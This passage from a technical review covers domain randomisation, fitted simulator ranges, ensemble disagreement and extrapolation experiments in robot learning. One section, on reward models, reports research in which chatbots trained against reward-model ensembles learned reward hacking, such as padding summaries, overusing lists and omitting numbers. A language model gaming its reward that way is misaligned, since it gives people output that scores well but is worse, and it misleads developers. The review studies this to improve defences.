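A continuous range contains infinitely many simulators, so $M$ cannot measure its size. Chen and colleagues replace the factor $M$ with $1/\nu_\epsilon$, where $\nu_\epsilon$ is the probability that training draws a simulator within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, and add a term $L\epsilon$ for the difference between neighbouring simulators. This requires the policy's score to change at a rate of at most $L$ near the real parameters. If the real floor has friction 0.8 and $\epsilon=0.05$, sampling uniformly from 0.6 to 1.0 falls within $\epsilon$ of the real value a quarter of the time, so the factor is 4. Sampling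 from 0.05 to 4.5, the range used for the other four-legged robot, gives a factor of about 45. With eight independent parameters that each fall within $\epsilon$ a quarter of the time, the factor is $4^8$, or 65,536.

### Ways to choose the range

Many developers choose the range by hand, starting from the manufacturer's values and allowing some tolerance. Xu and Tran did this for a cart that swings up a pole and balances it. Their first swing-up policy, trained without randomisation, worked in simulation but broke a plastic wheel on the real cart in under two seconds. They then analysed which parameters affected the result most, drew those evenly from intervals around their nominal values and widened the intervals gradually during training. They also filtered the motor commands to remove rapid oscillations. The new policy worked in all their experiments, though the filter probably deserves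 part of the credit. (Other methods widen the range automatically as the policy improves.)

Developers who have recordings from the real system can fit the range of simulator parameters to them. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) starts with a broad prior distribution over the parameters, draws many settings from it, simulates each one and trains a network to predict the distribution of the settings from the simulated motion. Given a recording of the real robot, the network then outputs a distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. This distribution can have several peaks, so it can show that quite different settings explain the same motion, which a single best estimate would hide.

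*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) fits a mean and a variance for each simulator parameter, using recordings that can come from an existing safe policy or from a person guiding the robot by hand.

1. Start with a guess for the means and variances, and draw a set of simulators from that distribution.
2. Put every simulator into a recorded real state, replay the real actions that followed and note where each one ends up.
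3. Fit a normal distribution to these end states, add an allowance for measurement noise and compute how likely the real end state is under it.
4. Repeat this for the whole recording, then adjust the means and variances to make the real data more likely. Continue until the fit stops improving.

The policy then trains on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. The recordings must contain the relevant behaviour. For example, Tiboni and colleagues note that an object's friction cannot be inferred if the object never moves.

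Developers without real data can still search for a range in which the task is possible. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) starts with a deliberately wide range and shifts the training distribution towards simulators where the current policy scores well. A penalty for moving too far from the original range keeps the distribution from shrinking to a few easy cases. For a simulated two-legged runner, the friction range started at −3 to 10 and ended at 0.65 to 4.39, which removed the physically impossible negative values. For a one-legged hopper, the range ended at −3 to 3, which still included negative values.

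This search finds conditions that the policy can handle, which may differ from the conditions it will encounter. It would be a poor way to choose a test range because it gives less weight to the conditions where the policy fails. Mozifian and colleagues avoided this problem by testing over the original wide range.

### What a fitted range converges to

Fickinger and colleagues study whether fitting a range to recordings, as in *DROPO*, finds the real parameters as the data grow. Their data are $N$ transitions, each consisting of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s_i'$. The fit uses a normal distribution $p_\phi$ over the parameters, where $\phi$ stands for its mean and covariance, and maximises the average log-likelihood

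$$L_N(\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

Here $P_\xi$ is the probability (or probability density) of the next state in simulator $\xi$. The proofs use the following assumptions:

- The real system lies in the family, so some parameter setting $\xi^*$ reproduces its behaviour exactly.
- The transitions are independent draws from one distribution. For the weaker of the two results below, a recording process whose statistics stay stable over time is enough.
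- The probabilities change continuously with the parameters and have an upper limit, and the search covers a bounded region.
- Every recorded transition has at least some fixed positive probability under every distribution that the fit considers. If the real robot once slid in a way that a candidate distribution ruled out, that candidate's log-likelihood would be minus infinity. Fickinger and colleagues call this a strong requirement, since even ordinary Gaussian noise violates it, and they relax it for the weaker result.
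- The parameters are identifiable, meaning that only $\xi^*$, with no spread around it, reproduces the real behaviour in the recorded situations. Recordings of a robot pushing a box at constant speed would not suffice, because the force depends only on mass times friction. A 1 kg box with friction 0.6 and a 2 kg box with friction 0.3 would look the same until the robot sped up.

With unlimited data, the log-likelihood is a constant minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the fitted and real probabilities and is zero only when they agree. By identifiability, the only maximum is at $\xi^*$ with zero spread. As $N$ grows, the measured curve $L_N$ gets close to the unlimited-data curve everywhere at once, so its highest point moves towards $\xi^*$.

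Weak consistency means that, for any margin of error, the probability that the fit falls outside that margin goes to zero as the data grow. Strong consistency means that, with probability 1, the fit eventually stays within the margin. Strong consistency requires one more assumption, a limit on how fast the log-likelihood of any transition can change with $\phi$. Neither theorem gives the number of recordings needed, so a developer can't use them to determine whether the current range is good enough.

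If the fit succeeds, it improves on uniform sampling. When the real simulator gets half of the training draws in a finite family, the averaging argument above bounds the gap by $2C$ instead of $MC$. When the recordings don't distinguish between several parameter settings, the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. Fickinger and colleagues cannot say how large that set is without further assumptions.

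The spread of the fitted range describes variation within the data, not ignorance about the parameters, because the likelihood averages over the parameters separately for each transition, as if friction changed at every step. With a single recorded transition, the best fit is the one parameter setting that makes that transition most likely, so the range has no spread. A range fitted on one dry floor can therefore be narrow with little data, and it will still be narrow with plenty.

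### When the real system is outside the family

If no parameter setting reproduces the real system, the fit approaches the distribution with the smallest average mismatch on the recorded situations. Fickinger and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the fitted and real systems give to any set of next states. The policy's gap in the real system is then at most its gap in the fitted system plus $2H^2\Delta$. (The theorem has 4 instead of 2, but the proof gives 2.) With $H=100$ steps and $\Delta=0.001$, the extra term is 20 points out of a possible 100. With 1,000 steps it is 2,000 points out of a possible 1,000, so the bound is useless. The theorem also applies to a system that redraws its parameters at every step, whereas domain randomisation usually draws them once per episode.

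The width of the fitted range depends on the allowance for measurement noise. Tiboni and colleagues explain that if the allowance is too small, the fit attributes every unexplained effect to varying parameters and the range becomes too wide. If the allowance is too large, the fit treats those effects as noise and the range shrinks towards a single point. They recommend raising the allowance until the error between simulated and real motion stops falling noticeably.

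A wide fitted range can thus mean that the simulator lacks a mechanism. Suppose a robot records the soft-close drawer, which slides easily at first and then resists. A fit with a small noise allowance would widen the friction range to include both low and high values. Each training episode would still have one constant friction, so none would contain a drawer that stiffens partway. The wider range may help anyway. In one of Tiboni and colleagues' experiments, the fitted distribution compensated for an effect that the simulator lacked.

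### Optimism about the training simulators

The bounds so far assume that training uses the whole distribution $\nu$, but in practice it uses a finite sample of simulators. A policy's score on that sample tends to be too high, because training chose the policy for doing well there. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters) calls this simulation optimisation bias and defines it as the expected value of the best score achievable on $n$ sampled simulators, minus the best score achievable over the whole distribution.

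For example, suppose half of all simulated floors are wet. A cautious policy scores 6 on every floor, while a fast one scores 10 on dry floors and 0 on wet ones, for a true average of 5. A developer draws two floors at random and keeps the policy with the higher average score on them. Both floors are dry a quarter of the time, and the developer then keeps the fast policy, with a score of 10. Otherwise the developer keeps the cautious policy, with a score of 6. The kept policy's score on the drawn floors is 7 on average, but the best true average of either policy is 6, so the bias is 1 point. With ten floors, the bias falls to about 0.24.

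Testing the finished policy on fresh simulators removes this bias from its score. It does not show how much better another policy could have done, a shortfall that Muratore and colleagues call the optimality gap. Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates an upper limit for it as follows:

1. Train a candidate policy on one sample of simulators.
2. Draw a fresh sample and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate. Do this several times, with a new sample each time.
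3. Run the candidate and each reference on the simulators where that reference trained, with the same starting states and noise, and record the difference in score.
4. Resample these differences with replacement many times and compute the mean each time. The upper confidence bound is twice the original mean minus a low quantile of the resampled means. For example, a mean of 40 and a 5% quantile of 31 give a bound of 49.
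5. If the bound is above a chosen limit, start again with larger samples.

The references have an advantage in this comparison because they trained on the simulators used for it. On average, this makes the estimated gap too large, so the same optimism now makes the estimate conservative. But this holds only if the references are the best policies for their samples, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee. When a reference does worse than the candidate, SPOTA substitutes another reference or, failing that, counts the difference as zero.

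The stated confidence is approximate at best for two further reasons. The resampling treats all differences as independent, but differences from the same reference are related. Repeating the procedure until the bound is low enough also gives a poor candidate several chances to pass, as with the repeated certificates above.

The bound covers new simulators from the same distribution. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the real system is covered too, and that nobody can guarantee this. All the policies lost more performance on their real cart with a pole than on their other machine, a plate that balances a ball. They suspect the cause was effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

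### Wide and narrow ranges

A wide range is more likely to contain the real conditions, and there is strong evidence against very narrow ranges. Muratore and colleagues also trained policies on a single nominal simulator. These policies solved both tasks in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 trials on the real ball-balancing plate and in all ten trials on the real cart.

The argument for a narrower range is that one policy must serve every condition in it. Suppose a robot without memory chooses one walking speed. If the speed exceeds the floor's friction, the robot falls and scores 0. Otherwise, its score equals its speed. With friction drawn uniformly from 0.6 to 1.0, the best speed is 0.6 and the robot never falls in training. With friction drawn from 0.1 to 1.0, the best speed is 0.5. The second policy is slower on high-friction floors, but it stays upright on floors with friction between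 0.5 and 0.6, where the first would fall.

The policy also falls on 44% of the floors in its own training range, just as the lunar lander fails with weak engines that its training range included. Avoiding those falls would require a speed of 0.1, and the average score would drop from 0.28 to 0.1. Some methods, such as *EPOpt*, give the worst cases more weight, which further reduces speed on ordinary floors.

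Very wide ranges can also include impossible tasks. Mozifian and colleagues trained a separate policy for each parameter setting on a grid, then compared these with a single policy trained evenly over the whole grid. The single policy performed worse. They also found that wide ranges can slow training.

Training on a narrow range of simulated conditions has less advantage when the policy has memory. A robot that could judge the friction from its first few steps could walk slowly on wet vinyl and quickly on carpet, so training on a wide range would worsen its performance mainly during those steps. A wide range is less necessary when the developer has real recordings that include the conditions the robot will meet later. Before release, a developer can measure how much performance is lost by training on too wide a range, by comparing the policy in simulation with policies trained for single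 settings. Failures caused by leaving out a condition appear only on real hardware, which favours the wider range where a fall is expensive.

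## Theory of disagreement between trained networks

The bounds on sampled conditions all depend on somebody choosing the conditions, but an ensemble can be used without that choice. How useful disagreement among its members is as a warning depends on why they differ and how their disagreement relates to the error.

### Procedure and measures

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the procedure of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues:

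1. Fix one network design and one training set.
2. Give each member its own random starting weights and its own random order of training examples.
3. Train every member on the whole training set, separately from the others.
4. Run each new input through all the members and average their predictions.

Ensembles are usually small, often five or ten members, because each member costs as much as a full network.

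When the members predict a number, such as a robot's stopping distance, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance of their predictions. For $K$ members with predictions $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and average $\bar f$, it is

$$V=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-\bar f)^2 .$$

Often each member also predicts how noisy the answer is. The ensemble's total variance is then the average of the predicted noise variances (the aleatoric part) plus $V$ (the epistemic part). Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) give this standard split in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*.

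When the members predict probabilities for several outcomes, the usual measure uses entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$. Entropy is zero for a certain outcome and 0.693 nats for a fair coin. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

$$D=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

Suppose three ensemble members predict that a robot will slip with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The entropies of the individual predictions are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325, which average 0.448. The disagreement is the difference, about 0.245 nats. If all three members predict 0.5 instead, the average prediction is the same but the disagreement is zero, because learning which member is most accurate would not change the forecast.

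When the members' probabilities are close together, $D$ is roughly their variance divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Even for probabilities as widely spread as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this approximation gives 0.213, which is fairly close to the exact value.

Neither formula includes the true outcome, so three ensemble members that all assign a slip a probability of 0.01 have zero disagreement whether or not the robot then slips.

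### Why members differ

A toy model shows where disagreement comes from. Suppose a robot predicts its stopping distance as $w_1\times\text{speed}+w_2\times\text{wetness}$, and all its training data come from dry floors, where wetness is 0. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so $w_2$ never moves from its random starting value. Five ensemble members trained this way agree on dry floors, where $w_2$ has no effect, but disagree on wet floors because each has a different random $w_2$.

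The amount of disagreement does not depend on how slippery water is. If the starting values of $w_2$ are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true $w_2$ is 2 metres, the predictions for a fully wet floor (wetness 1) differ by about 0.1 metres and are all about 2 metres too short. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This would pull $w_2$ to zero in every member, so the disagreement would vanish but the 2-metre error would remain.

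Real networks have far more weights, and many different settings of those weights fit the training data about equally well. A member's random starting weights and the order of its training examples determine which setting it reaches, and so what it predicts away from those examples.

Jain and Bates investigate what quantity this disagreement estimates. Their target is a Bayesian quantity, the average amount someone would learn about the answer to one input by being told the right network weights. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so they approximate it with the bootstrap. They give every training example a random weight, retrain, repeat several times and measure the disagreement among the resulting networks. They prove that the ratio of the Bayesian quantity to this estimate approaches 1 as the training set grows.

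The bootstrap's retrained networks differ partly because of the reweighted data and partly because of the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of examples. Across four classification tasks, on photographs, skin images and news articles, the part due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to the seed. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. Its disagreement was 83% to 94% as large as the bootstrap's seed part and ranked inputs in nearly the same order. So a deep ensemble mostly measures how much a prediction depends on the random seed, which was the larger source of the bootstrap's uncertainty in these tasks.

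The proof supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly, that the data single out this setting, and that training finds the best fit. Under those conditions every seed would lead to practically the same network, so the seed part would be close to zero. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions about the weights look doubtful for deep networks. The assumptions also exclude the hidden fact in Young's construction and the robot trained on dry floors, whose data contain no information about $w_2$.

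### Shared errors

Members have the same training set, design and training method, so they can also make the same mistakes. If the right answer is $y$, then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+V .$$

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of the ensemble's prediction plus the disagreement, which is the variance of the members' predictions. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the members' average squared error but no maximum. Members that predict 4, 5 and 6 have a variance of 0.67 whether the right answer is 5 or 20.

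Adding members to an ensemble does not remove an error they share. If each member's error is the sum of a shared part $b$ and an independent part with variance $v$, the expected squared error of the average of $K$ members is $b^2+v/K$. For the robot on a wet floor, $b=2$ and $v=0.01$, so the expected squared error is 4.002 with five members and 4.00002 with five hundred.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trace one kind of shared error to the way networks continue a curve beyond the data. Many networks use ReLU units, whose output is flat up to some point and then follows a sloping line. Combining these units produces a curve made of connected straight pieces. The curve doesn't bend beyond the last training example, so its outermost piece continues forever.

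Rocha and colleagues use the curve $x^2$ as an example, with training data between −3 and 3. The slope at $x=3$ is 6, so a well-fitted network continues roughly as $6x-9$ beyond that point. At $x=6$ this gives 27, whereas the true value is 36. Three ensemble members with final slopes of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 would predict 26.7, 27.0 and 27.3, so they would agree to within 0.6 but all be wrong by about 9. The same problem occurs with smoother units. Rocha and colleagues also trained a network with GELU units, which are standard in language models, and at $x=200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

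They then tested ensembles on a target that falls with the square of the distance $r$ from a centre. For an ensemble of ordinary networks at radii outside the training data, the error was 2.42 and the ratio of disagreement to error was 0.09, so the disagreement was about 0.22. If both figures are root mean squares, disagreement made up less than 1% of the members' squared error.

Another ensemble computed $r$ exactly before passing it to the networks, so rotating an input around the centre could not change the prediction. Its error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at unseen angles, where its disagreement was a cautious estimate of the error, at 1.85 times its size. The built-in symmetry did not help at unseen radii, where the error was 4.88, about twice that of the ordinary networks, and disagreement did not reliably signal it.

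Continuing in a straight line is correct if the target consists of straight pieces and the training data include every bend. Some networks behave differently far from their training data. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues in which networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, drifted towards one constant prediction as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Ensemble members that fall back on the same constant also agree with each other, and people may be less suspicious of a plausible constant than of a wild extrapolation.

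### Large networks and graph networks

If disagreement comes from randomness in training, averaging out the randomness also removes the disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Kirsch grouped the networks in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and treated each group's average prediction as one member. The larger the groups, the less they disagreed about photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories. Disagreement also became slightly worse at separating those photographs from ordinary ones. Every grouping used the same 24 networks, but averaging hid the differences between networks in the same group.

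This effect can be large. In the slipping robot example, if each member averages the predictions of 100 networks, each equally likely to predict 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, the expected disagreement is only about 0.002 nats.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does similar averaging internally, because each layer adds up the outputs of many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less, both on new digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten dissimilar sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement. This fits the hypothesis, though Kirsch notes that other explanations are possible. The networks are also tiny by current standards.

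The practical effect of the collapse is less clear. In the same experiment, disagreement separated digits from clothing slightly better in wider networks, even though the gap between the average scores had shrunk. An alarm that only ranks inputs by disagreement may therefore still work, but a fixed threshold set on a small model would probably be too high for a larger one.

The design of a network can have a similar effect. Vieira and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which process linked items such as road junctions or atoms and repeatedly mix information between neighbouring items. In image studies, an ensemble typically gives the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network. With five graph networks, the gain was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for regression. The members made very similar predictions, and Vieira and colleagues derive a bound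 that links this similarity to the smoothing that mixing causes.

On a road map with traffic speeds, the ensemble predicted speeds better than a baseline that gave every road the same forecast (the mean and spread of the training data). But its probability forecasts scored much worse than the baseline's because its uncertainty was far too low. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured roads, did best on both speed predictions and probability forecasts.

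### Cheaper ensembles

Five networks cost five times as much as one, so several methods let the members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba proposed in 2020, keeps one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's own weights are

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 1,008,000 numbers for four members instead of four million.

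Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that BatchEnsemble behaves much like one network. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, its members' disagreement was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for a deep ensemble. On house numbers, the figures were 0.010 and 0.277. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 93.8%, close to the single network's 94.1% and below the deep ensemble's 95.2%. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its members had nearly identical weights and predictions.

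Wen and colleagues had reported stronger results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to scale, since the original experiments used larger networks and longer training.

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for tables and time series, finding that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles in accuracy and in the quality of its uncertainty estimates. But its members disagreed less than those of a deep ensemble when conditions changed. In one test, the researchers removed extreme values of two important variables from the training data, then tested the models on those values. On their California dataset, disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble.

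These figures are variances, and the mean squared error of both methods was only about 0.03, so both overestimated their error. The deep ensemble did so by more, but its full probability forecast still scored better, so more disagreement was not clearly better here. No fixed factor converts disagreement into error, because the ordinary networks on the inverse-square target underestimated their error elevenfold.

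A design that needs even less computation gives all members the same network except for the last layer. These members easily converge on the same function. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and Spadon, 2026) counters this by penalizing correlated activity between members during training. On ordinary images, the variance between predictions was 0.0093 with this penalty, compared with 0.00005 with an earlier penalty on the weights and 0.0221 for a deep ensemble. The new penalty also improved the detection of unrelated images. But no last layer can distinguish a strange image from a familiar one if the shared layers give both the same features.

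### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, and it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models helps if, when one member wrongly gives an answer a high score, others give it a low one. Gleave and Irving reported negative results in 2022 and suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic in 2023 after experiments with artificial preference labels.

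In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how sharing a pretrained base affects disagreement between reward models. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on every task. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On text that a language model had optimised for a high score, they disagreed, and those with different bases disagreed more than those that shared one.

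Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained base. In one test, reward models picked the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 90% of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with members that shared a base, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

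Separate pretraining did not prevent every hack. After a chatbot was trained against such an ensemble, about half of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and in a task that rewarded factual accuracy, they left out numbers. Every member scored these changes as improvements because training had moved the outputs into a region where all the members extrapolated in the same wrong way, much as Suwandi's planner always picks the one sequence that its model misjudges. Ordinary test inputs would rarely fall in such a region.

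Later work, including *UMM-RM* (2025), has looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* describes designs that put several output heads on one shared network, or that give each member a small set of extra weights (LoRA). The LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than the separate heads, probably because their members had more freedom to differ. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into one, which can make the scores more reliable on unfamiliar text but leaves no disagreement to measure.

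### The objection to out-of-distribution detection

Researchers often judge disagreement by how well it detects OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is unsuited to this task. A network trained to tell cars from trucks learns features that separate the two. If a photograph of a dog happens to have some of the truck features, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. Detection requires knowing whether the image comes from a different distribution, but the network's confidence only reflects which of the two labels fits better.

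Their experiments show errors in both directions. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, show several objects, and models give uncertain predictions for them even though they come from the training distribution. Across 14 image models, the uncertainty scores missed over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution ones.

Someone estimating risk wants to know something else again, namely whether the system will fail. The answers can all differ:

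| Input | From a different distribution? | Uncertain about the label? | Wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog, shown to a car-or-truck classifier | Yes | Not necessarily | Always |
| An ordinary photograph of several objects | No | Often | Sometimes |
| A scan from a new hospital that the model reads correctly | Yes | Usually not | No |

Li and colleagues want models to cope with scans from a new hospital rather than flag them. A detector that flagged all such scans would correctly identify the change in distribution but would not help predict which scans a model will get wrong. Part of their objection therefore matters less for risk estimation, where a disagreement score should ignore harmless changes. The confidently mislabelled dog is a problem both for detecting changes in distribution and for estimating risk.

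The same paper extends the objection to ensembles with a limiting case. With unlimited data from the original distribution, uncertainty about the weights disappears, and so does disagreement between the networks, but the classifier can still receive an input unlike anything in that distribution. In a small demonstration with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a classifier that tracked uncertainty about its last layer became worse at detecting other kinds of images as its training set grew.

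This argument works only if the original data determine the weights. Data from dry floors do not determine the robot's weights, so without weight decay the disagreement about wet floors would remain no matter how many dry walks were added. Ensembles also improve detection of unfamiliar images in some benchmarks. Given one ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph and one image of a house number, Zamyatin and colleagues' deep ensemble ranked the house number as more unfamiliar 92% of the time, compared with 89% for a single network.

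An experiment by Rocha and colleagues shows that whether disagreement ranks queries correctly depends on what it is meant to predict. They trained an ensemble on the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ near a centre and tested it further out. Because the sine repeats, someone who knew the formula could answer 56% of the distant queries from the training data alone. The members disagreed more on those queries than on the rest (0.78 against 0.57), so Rocha and colleagues conclude that disagreement ranks the queries backwards. But the ensemble had not learned the formula, and its error was also slightly higher on those queries (4.43 against 4.21), so disagreement correctly ranked the two groups by the ensemble's own error.

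## Controlled experiments beyond the sampled range

In a controlled experiment, researchers train a policy under one set of conditions and test it under others that they choose. The test usually takes place in a simulator, so they know exactly which parameters left the training range and by how much. They can therefore measure how much performance drops under a known violation of the coverage assumption. The experiment does not measure how often, or how far, real conditions leave the range, so researchers also need measurements of those conditions to estimate deployment risk.

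### A parameter that training held fixed

Rajeswaran and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2016 with a simulated one-legged hopper, which earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. Their algorithm, EPOpt, repeats four steps:

1. Draw 240 simulators from a chosen distribution over the environment parameters.
2. Run the current policy once in each.
3. Keep the 10% of runs with the lowest total reward.
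4. Update the policy using only those 24 runs.

This roughly maximises the average score in the worst simulators, which is a form of conditional value at risk. Starting with only the worst runs made learning unstable, probably because a policy needs some good runs to learn to hop. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs at first and switched to the worst ones later.

In the first test, each simulator's torso mass came from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. The resulting policy hopped well at every mass tested in that range. Policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass differed even slightly from that value.

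Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator, varied only the friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and then tested the policy at other masses. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had also varied the mass. Varying some parameters in training can therefore make a policy more robust to changes in another, perhaps because the policy learns to correct its balance more strongly in general.

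Rajeswaran and colleagues treat the fixed mass as a stand-in for effects that a simulator lacks. It is a mild one, because a heavier torso only changes a parameter in equations the simulator already contains. No setting of those parameters reproduces the soft-close drawer's behavior, and this experiment doesn't test how a policy would perform with such a drawer.

They also started training with a range of masses and frictions far from the target's. After each episode in the target, they computed how likely the observed motion was under many candidate settings, shifted the distribution towards the more likely ones and retrained the policy. The hopper could move forward without falling after 5 episodes, and the policy was good after 11. Ordinary training from scratch in the target would have taken more than 20,000 episodes to reach the same level.

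The conditions favoured this recovery. The target was itself a simulator, so one candidate setting matched it exactly. Rajeswaran and colleagues also drew the candidates evenly from the whole parameter space. If they had drawn them from the initial distribution, few would have been near the true values, and they note that adaptation becomes unreliable in that case.

### Fixed, random and extreme versions

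Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several algorithms on six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running on two legs. They built three versions of each task:

- **Fixed:** every parameter keeps its default value. The hopper's friction, for example, is always 0.8.
- **Random:** each episode draws every parameter evenly from an interval around the default, such as 0.5 to 1.1 for friction.
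- **Extreme:** each episode draws every parameter from the two intervals just beyond, such as 0.2 to 0.5 and 1.1 to 1.4 for friction.

In the extreme version, all the parameters are outside the random range at once. A very slippery floor always comes with unusual body density and motor power, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the floor alone.

Packer and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the policy reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. They summarised each algorithm with three scores. Default is the success rate after training and testing on the fixed version, and Interpolation is the same for the random version. Extrapolation combines three success rates:

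$$\text{Extrapolation}=\left(s_{\text{fixed}\to\text{random}}\times s_{\text{fixed}\to\text{extreme}}\times s_{\text{random}\to\text{extreme}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Only the last of these rates comes from training over a range and testing outside it. The other two come from policies trained without randomisation, so a low Extrapolation score alone does not show that randomised training failed.

The main comparison involved two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, each with and without EPOpt's selection of the worst runs. These are the average success rates over the six tasks, for networks without memory:

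| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2% | 8% | 2% |

EPOpt seems to help PPO, but A2C with EPOpt generally failed to train even on the fixed version. Plain A2C had the highest Extrapolation score. Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms trained with some variation may generalise better than methods designed to generalise.

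Much of EPOpt's advantage with PPO comes from a single task, keeping a pendulum upright. Plain PPO scored 32% in Interpolation on this task but 0% in the default setting, so it never learned the task when it trained on the fixed version. Its 0% in Extrapolation is therefore due more to failed training than to poor generalisation. Without the pendulum, the three averages are 94%, 78% and 58% for plain PPO and 82%, 87% and 60% for PPO with EPOpt, so EPOpt's lead in Extrapolation shrinks from 11 points to 2.

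On the hopper, plain PPO's success rate fell from 86% under default conditions to 40% in Interpolation and 10% in Extrapolation. With EPOpt the rates were 59%, 81% and 21%, but they varied widely between five repeats. The 59% had a standard deviation of 48 points, which is only possible if some repeats succeeded nearly every time and others almost never did. A developer who trained one such policy and tested it only under default conditions could easily misjudge the method.

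Conditions outside the range can also be easier than those inside it. In one task, an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill within a time limit. PPO scored 84% in Interpolation and 90% in Extrapolation. Packer and colleagues mapped the rewards over the parameter values and found that the extreme version contains many cars with a strong push, which climb the hill quickly.

The size of these losses depends on the ranges, which Packer and colleagues chose by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The hopper's drop to 10% shows that a policy can lose most of its ability outside the training range, but a milder extreme version would have produced a smaller drop. The experiment also does not establish whether a real robot would encounter floors with friction values of 0.2 to 0.5.

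Newer work separates the width of the training range from the difficulty of the test. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) widened the training range in five steps while keeping two sets of test conditions fixed. One of these, the shifted test set, lies entirely outside the two narrowest ranges, partly outside the middle one and inside the two widest. Packer and colleagues, by contrast, changed the test conditions between Interpolation and Extrapolation.

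Hamed and colleagues trained three algorithms on 18 tasks: PPO, one that reuses stored experience, and one that plans ahead with a learned model of the robot's motion. All three could benefit from randomisation, and none had a consistent advantage. The effect varied with the task, the algorithm, the width of the range and the test set, so developers have no general figure for how much performance a new robot would lose outside the range.

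### Ensembles with few training environments

Training can also miss conditions because it samples too few of them, even from the right distribution. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They drew the training and test environments from the same distribution, so their results concern gaps between samples rather than a shifted range.

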